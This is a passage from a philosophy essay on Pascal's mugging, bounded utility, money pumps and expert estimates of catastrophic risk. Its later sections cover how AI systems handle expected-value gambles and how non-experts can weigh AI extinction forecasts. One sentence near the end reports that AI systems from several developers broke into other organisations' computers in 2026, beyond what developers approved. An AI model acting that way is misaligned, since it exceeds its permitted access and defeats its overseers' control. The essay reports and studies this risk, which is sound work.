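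This shows that the sums almost certainly differ, but not that the sum for paying is larger. Among the stories in which the mugger has powers, his speech probably is a reason to pay. But if his behaviour also makes it less likely that he has powers, Pascal may expect more from some silent benefactor who dislikes muggers. Then every increase in the stakes would strengthen the reason to refuse. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than the other. This reasonably describes his ignorance, but being unable to tell which sum is larger is different from knowing that they are equal. If he maximises expected value with no limit, his decision depends on which sum is larger, and nobody can estimate the difference.

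Cancellation is more convincing when nobody has suggested how an action could have the effect. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but keeping hold of it might too. Cancellation fails when there is a mechanism. Hiller and Hasan agree that a short drive has a tiny chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the possible benefit doesn't cancel out the possible harm. An expert's warning usually comes with a mechanism too. If the virologist can explain how the laboratory procedure might release a virus, you can't reply that stopping the procedure is just as likely to release one.

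### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bostrom's mugger also teases Pascal for being so confident that he can tell a liar from an honest man. "We are all fallible," the mugger says. This raises the question of whether anyone can be justified in being sure of something at odds of 10 quadrillion to one.

The best version of this argument is about experts who say that a risk is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

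P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but that could reduce the estimate by at most one in a billion. The 1 in 1,000 figure for a flaw may itself be too low. The paper cites a statistical model which suggests that if all biomedical journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted.

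Their test case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was that it might produce a clump of "strange matter," a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but the analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. That 0.3% is the chance that the analysis had failed to show that the risk was so low, not the chance of disaster.

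The safety case did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger.

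Physicists gave three arguments in sequence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Any tiny black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge; and if they were stable and neutral, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers cases where the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues praise this approach but don't consider it enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for such a low figure. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who made the safety case, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The risk could be that low if the physics is right, but hardly anyone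 could be that sure the physics is right.

Yudkowsky heard this argument at a conference and criticized it in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He objected to the two figures of 1 in 1,000, which he thought the speaker had made up, but not to the suggestion that the safety papers might be wrong. He also thought no physics paper could answer the argument, because someone could always say that the new paper might be wrong too. He would rather have debated a general rule about banning experiments whose safety nobody can prove with certainty.

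Yudkowsky is right about the made-up numbers, but a new paper could help by adding an independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. It is hard, though, to find arguments that don't rely on the same physics. Yudkowsky also admits that he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only once, an inconsistency he left unresolved.

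### Does the same doubt help the mugger?

Scott Alexander points out in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* that doubting an argument returns you to what you would have believed without it. If you are 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can reduce your probability by a factor of about 100 at most, whatever number the argument produces. But some small probabilities don't come from an argument that might be flawed. You give Bob a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players because you have no reason to single him out. You may have misunderstood the lottery, but your mistake is as likely to lower Bob's chances as to raise them.

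The mugger's story is more like Bob's ticket than the collider. To dismiss it, Pascal only has to notice that there are countless stories of this kind and nothing singles this one out. He doesn't have to prove that the man is not from the Seventh Dimension. Yudkowsky uses a similar thought to limit the argument from fallibility. His mugger asks him whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. Yudkowsky says no, and still refuses to pay. If being fallible meant giving every claim a substantial probability, the total would exceed one. Suppose you gave at least a one in a million chance to each claim of the form "this man will give me exactly N happy days." At most one of the claims for N from 1 to 2 million can be true, but their probabilities would add up to at least two.

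This limit is sound, but it applies only to claims that exclude each other. "He can give me at least a million days" and "he can give me at least a billion days" can both be true, so their probabilities can add up to more than one. Someone who worries that she is overconfident about what is possible in general can therefore still worry about very large amounts. Yudkowsky thinks a claim must meet some condition before you need to worry that you are overconfident about it, but he doesn't say what the condition is. A mechanism that other specialists can examine would be a natural candidate, and it would distinguish the claim about the collider from the mugger's claim in the alley.

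Allowing for your own mistakes can also make you more sceptical. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with Pascal's friend Arnauld, who suggests planning for the next mugger in advance. If half of muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart, the right figure for any mugger he meets is the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he assumes the higher chance, the mugger will promise 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, just enough to look like a 50% profit. The offer is really worth only about 0.75 days, a 25% loss, so Pascal should plan to refuse it.

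Russell's Pascal, like Bostrom's, tells the mugger his probability before he hears the offer. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days for the offer to look equally attractive. That offer is really worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept. He therefore turns away muggers who seem relatively honest and pays those who seem especially dishonest. In a more realistic version of the model, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. That correction is enough for him to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. Correcting for error changes how much the mugger has to promise, but some finite promise is still large enough.

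### Disbelieving a claim and declining to act on it

Dismissing a claim can mean believing it is false or not acting on it. Pascal can believe the mugger's claim is false without giving it a probability of zero. If he gives it a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, he is more certain that the mugger is lying than he is of almost anything else, and he would be right to call the mugger a liar.

Whether he should keep his wallet depends on his decision rule. Yudkowsky thinks that refusing to pay reveals that he puts the probability at around 1 in 3↑↑↑3, but this follows only if he maximises expected value and sets no limit on utility. Someone who ignores very small chances can refuse and still believe that the chance is much higher than that. In the 2010 discussion, one participant suggested ignoring such chances as a rule of thumb, without assigning zero to anything. Another objected that this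 is just a different decision theory that nobody has stated or defended. The objection is fair, but it also means that the admission in step 1 never committed anyone to paying. To reach that conclusion, you would also need a view about how probability changes with the size of the promise and how to act on the probability that remains.

In the dam case, by contrast, a resident of the valley can have good reason to act on a warning she doesn't believe. Even after the engineer's warning, the chance of a dangerous crack is only 4%, so she should think there probably isn't one. She should still want someone to inspect the dam this week, and she might sensibly sleep somewhere else until they have.

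## Is openness to ever larger promises a real defect?

If you would pay any stranger who named a large enough number, something seems to be wrong with you, even if nobody can find the mistake in your reasoning. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal’s mugging*, reports a general view that it is irrational to be open to exploitation of this kind. But people who find the payer defective may have any of three complaints in mind:

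- Exploitation: anyone can take her money by naming a larger number.
- Takeover: remote possibilities crowd out all her ordinary aims.
- Breakdown: she can't rank her options at all.

### When people know that you pay

If Pascal hands over his wallet once, others will hear about it. As one participant in *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* pointed out, anyone could then use the same argument on him as often as they liked.

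An expected-value maximiser has a reason to refuse, because a reputation for paying attracts liars. Suppose Pascal is right that one request in 10 quadrillion is genuine. Once he is known to pay, he gets 1,000 times as many requests, with all the extra ones coming from liars. The chance that a given request is genuine falls to 1 in 10¹⁹, and the expected value of the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days falls from 100 days to a tenth of a day. His wallet is worth one happy day, so he should keep it.

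But the mugger can restore the original expected value by promising 1,000 times as many days. The incentive effect protects Pascal from every promise only if larger promises attract liars at least in proportion to their size. That can't continue indefinitely, because only so many people could lie to him, and they have only so many hours to do it.

### Threats and offers

Incentives matter more when the mugger makes a threat, as in Yudkowsky's version. If he knows that you never give in, he has nothing to gain by threatening you. Suppose that if you are known to pay, you receive 1,000 genuine threats, and one in 100 of these muggers kills his victims even after taking the money. Paying then leads to ten massacres. Suppose also that if you are known to refuse, only five muggers threaten you, and all five carry out their threats. Refusing is then the better policy, because it leads to five massacres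 instead of ten.

Five massacres are better than ten whether each one kills ten people or 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger gains nothing by adding another arrow. The result does depend on how many muggers your policy deters. If 20 muggers would carry out their threats anyway, you should pay. The policy also works only if muggers know about it in advance.

Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal what he calls a "business proposition," and leaves if Pascal refuses. Because he makes no threat, a commitment to ignore threats doesn't cover his offer, as the post that opened the forum discussion observed. Pascal could commit himself to refusing offers too, but a genuine Operator would then deal with someone else, and Pascal would lose a trade he values at 99 Utils.

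### Cheated, but not by his own standards

Defenders of paying the mugger can say that a person can be cheated without being irrational. Philosophers test for irrationality with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but end in a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the victim pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* adds that the exploiter should know no more than the victim does.

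The mugging doesn't show that Pascal's preferences are defective, because the mugger knows that he is lying and Pascal doesn't. By Pascal's own standards, he has bought a small chance of something wonderful at a good price. A careful collector who buys a brilliant forgery also loses money to a liar, but we don't blame her preferences.

Pascal is worse off than the collector in one respect, because being cheated teaches him almost nothing. The collector will be more careful next time, but Pascal already expected to be cheated, so even if a thousand muggers fail to return, his estimate for the next one hardly changes. Another participant in the forum discussion calculated that if each $10 payment had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of going to an honest mugger, someone with all the money in the world would still have a 94% chance of running out before meeting one.

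Kosonen's story "Pascal's Hell" involves no lying. Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin. If it lands on heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. He can do this 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the chance that the coin ever lands on heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the prize is so large. Satan then makes the same deal on other planets, until the universe is almost certain to contain no joy.

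Nobody in this story has lied, so Pascal can't blame bad information. He also can't say that following expected value works out better in the long run, because here refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy. A fanatic can still reply that the gamble was worth taking. The dispute is then about whether such a tiny chance can justify so much suffering, and calling Pascal exploitable adds little to it.

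### A money pump against someone who ignores small chances

People who refuse the mugger can be exploited too, sometimes in the stricter sense. Kosonen describes a money pump against people who treat small probabilities as zero. Suppose that Anna ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 and values money in proportion to its amount. She has a free ticket with a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning $1 million. She knows that she will receive two offers:

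1. Before the draw, she can pay $100 to cancel the second offer.
2. If she hasn't cancelled it and her ticket wins, she can exchange the $1 million for a 1 in 4 chance of $10 million.

Anna foresees that if her ticket wins, she will accept the exchange, because a 1 in 4 chance is far above her threshold and the gamble is worth $2.5 million to her. But before the draw, this plan gives her only a 1 in 20,000 chance of $10 million, which she treats as zero.

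| What Anna does | What she has before the draw | Expected value | Value to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million | $200 | $200 |
| Refuses to cancel, then accepts the exchange | 1 in 20,000 chance of $10 million | $500 | $0 |
| Pays $100 to cancel | 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million, minus $100 | $100 | $100 |

Anna wants to refuse both offers but expects to give in to the second, so she pays $100 to cancel it. Whether or not her ticket wins, she ends up $100 poorer than if she had refused both. The seller needed no secret information, and Anna knew everything in advance.

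Anna could avoid the loss by deciding to refuse both offers and sticking to that decision. Kosonen reasonably thinks this leads to unacceptable choices. If the ticket's chance of winning were only just above 1 in 10,000, Anna would have to commit to taking $1 million over a 99% chance of any sum, however large. She could also avoid the loss by never looking ahead, but that is a poor way to make decisions.

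Kosonen notes that people with unlimited utility face money pumps as well. Suppose a fanatic, Ben, holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives. He knows that after the game someone will offer to exchange his prize for a new game with one life subtracted from every prize. As we saw, he prefers an unplayed game to any finite prize, so he will accept. He would therefore give up half a life from his prize now to cancel that offer, although he could have kept the original game intact by refusing the exchange.

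Other ways of refusing the mugger have similar problems. Pascal might refuse because he avoids bets whose odds nobody knows, but Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people with this preference will also give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. Non-transitive preferences, the third option that Beckstead and Thomas describe, expose you to the classic money pump, in which you pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A again. Looking ahead stops this pump, but *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another that a persistent exploiter can use on people who look ahead.

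Someone who maximises the expected value of a bounded utility does better. She would neither pay to cancel Anna's second offer nor fall for Ben's exchange. But with a ceiling of 10¹⁸, as we saw, she would still pay Bostrom's mugger, so immunity to money pumps does not guarantee that she can turn down an absurd offer.

### Mugger and Moonshot

Perhaps paying is wrong less because of the odds than because of the kind of story the mugger tells. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, the warlord offers to release her medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would walk away from the man but play the warlord's game, and he asks what could justify the difference.

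He answers that snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our understanding of the world, whereas magic would force us to abandon that understanding. He first suggests that you may ignore any outcome far enough from your best model of how the world works. Ten heads in a row are improbable but close to that model, while invisible goblins that pull objects to the ground are far from it, even if they would change little in daily life.

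This causes problems when you are unsure which model is right. Kaczmarek imagines three theories that each predict a different outcome, two with a probability of 49% each and a third with 2%. If the third theory's outcome lies between the other two, it can have the smallest average distance from your models. You might then be allowed to ignore both likely outcomes and bet everything on the one with a 2% chance.

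He therefore revises the principle. You may ignore outlandish outcomes, which are those that happen only in models you scarcely believe. The mugger can't get round this by promising more, because even if his story begins with something ordinary, he will eventually have to promise more than any person could deliver in a world like the one we believe in.

This explains why we laugh at the mugger better than a fixed threshold for probabilities does, and it lets a fanatic refuse him without giving up her principles. It still needs a threshold, though, for how little belief in a model counts as scarcely any. Kaczmarek also admits a problem with letting people choose whether to ignore an outlandish outcome. Given two equally unlikely magical bets, one with twice the reward of the other, you could ignore the better one and take the worse. Requiring everyone to ignore both would solve this, but he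 is reluctant to call it irrational to take a chance on magic.

The principle doesn't help in Pascal's Hell either, because if Pascal already believes in Satan and his coin, the coin landing on heads is not outlandish.

### When long shots take over

This problem can arise without a mugger, since any silent passer-by might have the same powers. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* observed that if the argument works on you, you can mug yourself. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint without claiming any magic powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

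Suppose that an afternoon with your sister is worth one happy day, and that spending it some other way would raise the probability of 10³⁰ happy days by 1 in 10²⁰. The other activity is then worth ten billion afternoons with your sister. If your utility has no upper limit, possibilities like this will decide nearly every choice you make. One participant in the forum discussion thought you should explore instead of paying anybody, because what matters is whether the universe is much bigger than you think. You would keep your money, but exploring would still take the place of the afternoon with your sister.

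Experts' warnings can cause a similar problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger a possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. One objection is that this principle would prohibit almost any action if someone claimed it could cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. Relying on expertise would exclude the mugger, but not a qualified expert who sincerely gives a vast disaster a tiny probability.

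Defenders of expected value have a good reply to part of this complaint, which is that small chances of vast consequences must count for every option if they count for one. Staying healthy, keeping promises and having friends might also affect the distant future, so people who obsess over one remote possibility have usually forgotten the others. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends a check of this kind before we let a large expected value sway us. The check consists of a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses that would score as high or higher.

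A search like this might well lead you back to your sister, but you would be visiting her because friendships make people more effective. The pleasure of her company would count for almost nothing. Defenders can answer that enormous stakes should take priority over ordinary pleasures, as they would if you could stop a plague this afternoon. That answer is convincing when the evidence is good, but much less so when the ranking of your options depends on whether you guessed a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ or 1 in 10²³.

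Another participant in the forum discussion proposed an "anti-mugging axiom" to stop such possibilities from dominating decisions. It requires that, for any state of knowledge, the probability of an event times its utility stay below some limit. Critics found the limit hard to set. If it equals the value of 20 happy years, muggers can take nearly everything you have, and if it is lower, you might not save for retirement. Because the limit can vary with what you know, the mugger could also raise it by telling you something new. Using a single limit for every state of knowledge would prevent this, but if utility is unlimited, it would also make you as hard to convince as Yudkowsky's Muggle.

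### When no choice is best

Expected value still gives an answer when long shots dominate a person's decisions, but in other cases it gives none. The same forum discussion includes a "Reformed Mugger," who asks for nothing and offers you, once only, any amount of utility you name. Suppose that asking for 100 times as much always makes you only ten times less likely to get it. Asking for more then always has a higher expected value, so whatever amount you name, a larger one would have been better.

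You can at least compare any two requests you might make to the Reformed Mugger. But under the priors de Blanc studied, unlimited utility leaves the expected values undefined, so you can't even compare paying with refusing.

*Why I'm a fanatic* replies that such results reflect the strangeness of infinite values and divergent series, and that they trouble many views equally. The first point is reasonable, because fanaticism is a claim about finite prizes, and you can accept it without knowing how to add up an infinite series. The probabilities may also be at fault, since a prior that combines the leverage and complexity penalties would give every sum a definite value. But the results don't trouble these views equally, because bounded utility always gives a definite answer.

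Breakdown is the most serious of the three charges. Defenders answer the charge of exploitation by saying that the payer made a good bet by her own standards. They cannot say this if her standards give the bet no definite value.

### A person can refuse to go along

Few people are likely to live like this. A participant in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that we recognise some attempts to exploit our reasoning and tell the person to get lost, much as we would Pascal's mugger.

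Yudkowsky worried about a machine that would carry out the calculation and pay. Thousands of copies may use the same rule, so a trick that works on one works on all of them, and people can try it far more often than they could approach Pascal. The machine can also find unlikely gambles with huge payoffs that no mugger has thought of. A breakdown in the calculation would be harder to notice, because a program that adds up an endless series has to stop somewhere and so gives a finite answer. Each possible toss in the St Petersburg game adds $1 to its expected value, so a program that stops after 20 tosses values the game at $20, and one that stops after 1,000 values it at $1,000. A programmer who chose the stopping point to save time would also have set how much the machine pays.

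Experiments suggest that today's language models can behave like expected-value maximisers, though they are not pure ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game for dollars. They ran each model 30 times at a setting that allows some randomness and took its median bid. Although the game has infinite expected value, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10, which looks like human caution.

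The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and leaves an expected value of $21. Most models offered more for this worse game than for the original, and 26 of the 28 bid in line with its expected value. Telling the models to imagine they were human left 65% of their response patterns unchanged across this and three other variations. The models may have bid low at first because they had learned that people give small numbers in answer to this famous puzzle. If so, their caution might not carry over to a mugging in an unfamiliar form. The experiment didn't test that, and it had no human participants for comparison.

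Some models follow expected value closely with ordinary gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure option.

| Model | When the gamble had the higher expected value | When it had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |

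You would usually want an assistant that handles money to be open to ever larger promises, but that openness would be dangerous if a mugger could supply the numbers.

Copying human judgment wouldn't settle how such a machine should behave, because people disagree. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, studied choices between a lower chance of rescuing more people and a higher chance of rescuing fewer, and found that attitudes to risk varied widely. Developers can instead write a rule for the machine. A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a model to maximise expected utility, never to give in to threats that aren't credible, and always to give in when refusing risks overwhelming losses and the likelihood that the threat will be carried out is "sufficiently high." A model following this prompt would probably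 refuse Yudkowsky's mugger, whose threat isn't credible. But the prompt sets no threshold for the likelihood, so the model has to choose one.

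## Can a non-expert judge what experts say about AI risk?

In the autumn of 2026, several experts gave numerical estimates of AI risk. On 23 October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Irving's 50% estimate had appeared about three weeks earlier. Irving gives no date for the deaths, but thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

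In September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later ones that could improve themselves, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number that week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term."

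These people chose to speak, so their statements don't show what experts in general believe. Surveys are better for that. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel that began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

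In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high answers. Critics suspect that the researchers who replied differ from those who didn't. The researcher who led the survey responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the method looks weaker than it is because people have misunderstood it.

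In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

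| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

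### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of these differences arise because the experts were asked different questions. The 2026 panel also gave a median estimate of 62% for the chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts in another study thought some catastrophic harms would still have more than a 10% chance of happening if people took steps against them. But in that study, a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. A headline such as "experts fear AI catastrophe" could refer to any of these events.

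Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% could favour that as readily as one who puts it at 50%, so the result is weak evidence of how high researchers think the risk is.

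Individual experts differ even more than the medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. It warns that many people on its list give no date, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimate of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, below 0.01%, about ten thousand times lower than Yampolskiy's.

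Large differences remain when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A non-expert who gives both groups equal weight still has to choose between the ordinary average of those figures, about 10%, and the geometric average, about 1.5%.

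She might ask a chatbot instead, and would get a deceptively clear answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same text, so 241 of them may provide little more evidence than one, like the doctors who copy a colleague's diagnosis.

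### Who hears the argument to the end

People can also come to agree without copying each other. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this happens with unusual claims. People hear a first round of arguments, and most of those who find it unconvincing leave. The others raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well accept the claim, because most of those who were unconvinced have left.

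Suppose 1,000 people start listening. A hundred of them are inclined to believe this kind of argument, and each of those has a 90% chance of being persuaded in each round. The other 900 each have a 30% chance. Anyone who isn't persuaded in a round leaves.

| Round | People who hear it | Share of them it persuades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 36% |
| 2 | 360 | 45% |
| 3 | 162 | 60% |
| 4 | 97 | 75% |
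| 5 | 73 | 84% |

An outsider who asks the people who have studied the whole case will find that 84% accept it. But if all 1,000 people had completed every round, only 61 (6%) would have found it convincing. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

Trammell finds another effect more disturbing. If an argument has five steps, and each seems right to 70% of people independently, only 17% accept all five. But the sceptics reject different steps, and 70% of people accept any given step. Believers can therefore feel sure that each sceptic has made an obvious mistake, even though most people reject at least one step.

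People who come to hear about AI risk can give much higher estimates of it than other experts do. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to differences in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

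Selection doesn't show that the worried specialists are wrong, and AI researchers who dismiss the danger may have heard only the first round of arguments for it, or none. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little contact with the main ideas of AI safety.

A better test would present all the arguments to people who weren't already convinced. The 2022 tournament came fairly close. It paid participants to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. Most superforecasters kept their estimates at 1% or less, which suggests that the arguments convince outsiders less than their success among specialists implies. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, which would make the low estimates more striking. But the low estimates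 don't show that the arguments are wrong, because the tournament tested only how persuasive they were.

### People who sell what they warn about

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of disaster at 10–25% while his company builds some of the most powerful AI systems. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the industry itself has imposed. A company may benefit from making its product sound almost infinitely powerful, or from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it may also lose by frightening its customers and inviting rules that restrict its own work, so it isn't clear whether it gains more by exaggerating the risk or by playing it down.

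A non-expert can ask whether experts would issue the same warnings if they didn't believe them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Maxwell reports that he called the warnings "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press admit in private to being afraid. If he is right, they are sincere, which counts against the theory that they are lying to sell more AI. But sincere people can still be wrong, and Coxon is one man describing private conversations.

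People without a financial stake have also raised concerns. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. People with ties to the industry couldn't sign, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who supported the letter but had worked with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing and that everyone should be very worried about it. Mathematicians are well placed to judge how good AI has become at mathematics, which makes them useful independent witnesses to the speed of progress, but their expertise gives them no special knowledge of whether people will lose control of AI.

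Interests can influence sceptics too. LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which would also suffer from strict rules. People who run AI safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. Almost everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it, so a non-expert who ignores all interested parties will have hardly anyone left to ask.

A non-expert can reasonably be more suspicious of a company's proposed remedy than of its warning. In *P(doom)*, for example, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) agrees with all of Amodei's observations and largely shares his concerns, but strongly opposes his plan to slow the most advanced AI. He objects that the plan would let a few American companies decide who may use the technology, and that METR, the organisation that would check on them, has close ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also thinks humanity would have little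 to fear even if nobody slowed down. His doubts about the companies' motives support his opposition to the plan better than they support this belief.

### What forecasters have got right

A good record could overcome many of these suspicions. The organisers of the 2022 tournament have checked the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants clearly underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

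This is some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. They gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four benchmarks probably count as little more than one piece of evidence, because the same rapid progress explains the results on all of them. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and green energy, the two groups were about equally accurate.

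The organisers also found almost no link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about long-term dangers. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate, so a non-expert can't use the tournament's scores to decide which group to follow on extinction.

A non-expert can also compare some warnings with events. In 2026 AI systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, which fits earlier warnings that capable agents might act in ways their developers hadn't approved. The break-ins make it harder to believe that developers can reliably contain such systems. But Ronacher, who expects AI to be a nuisance that people can switch off, can explain them about as well as someone who expects extinction.

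### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster needs past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment to convince a sceptic, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

An insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from how often similar drivers crash. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI risk, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

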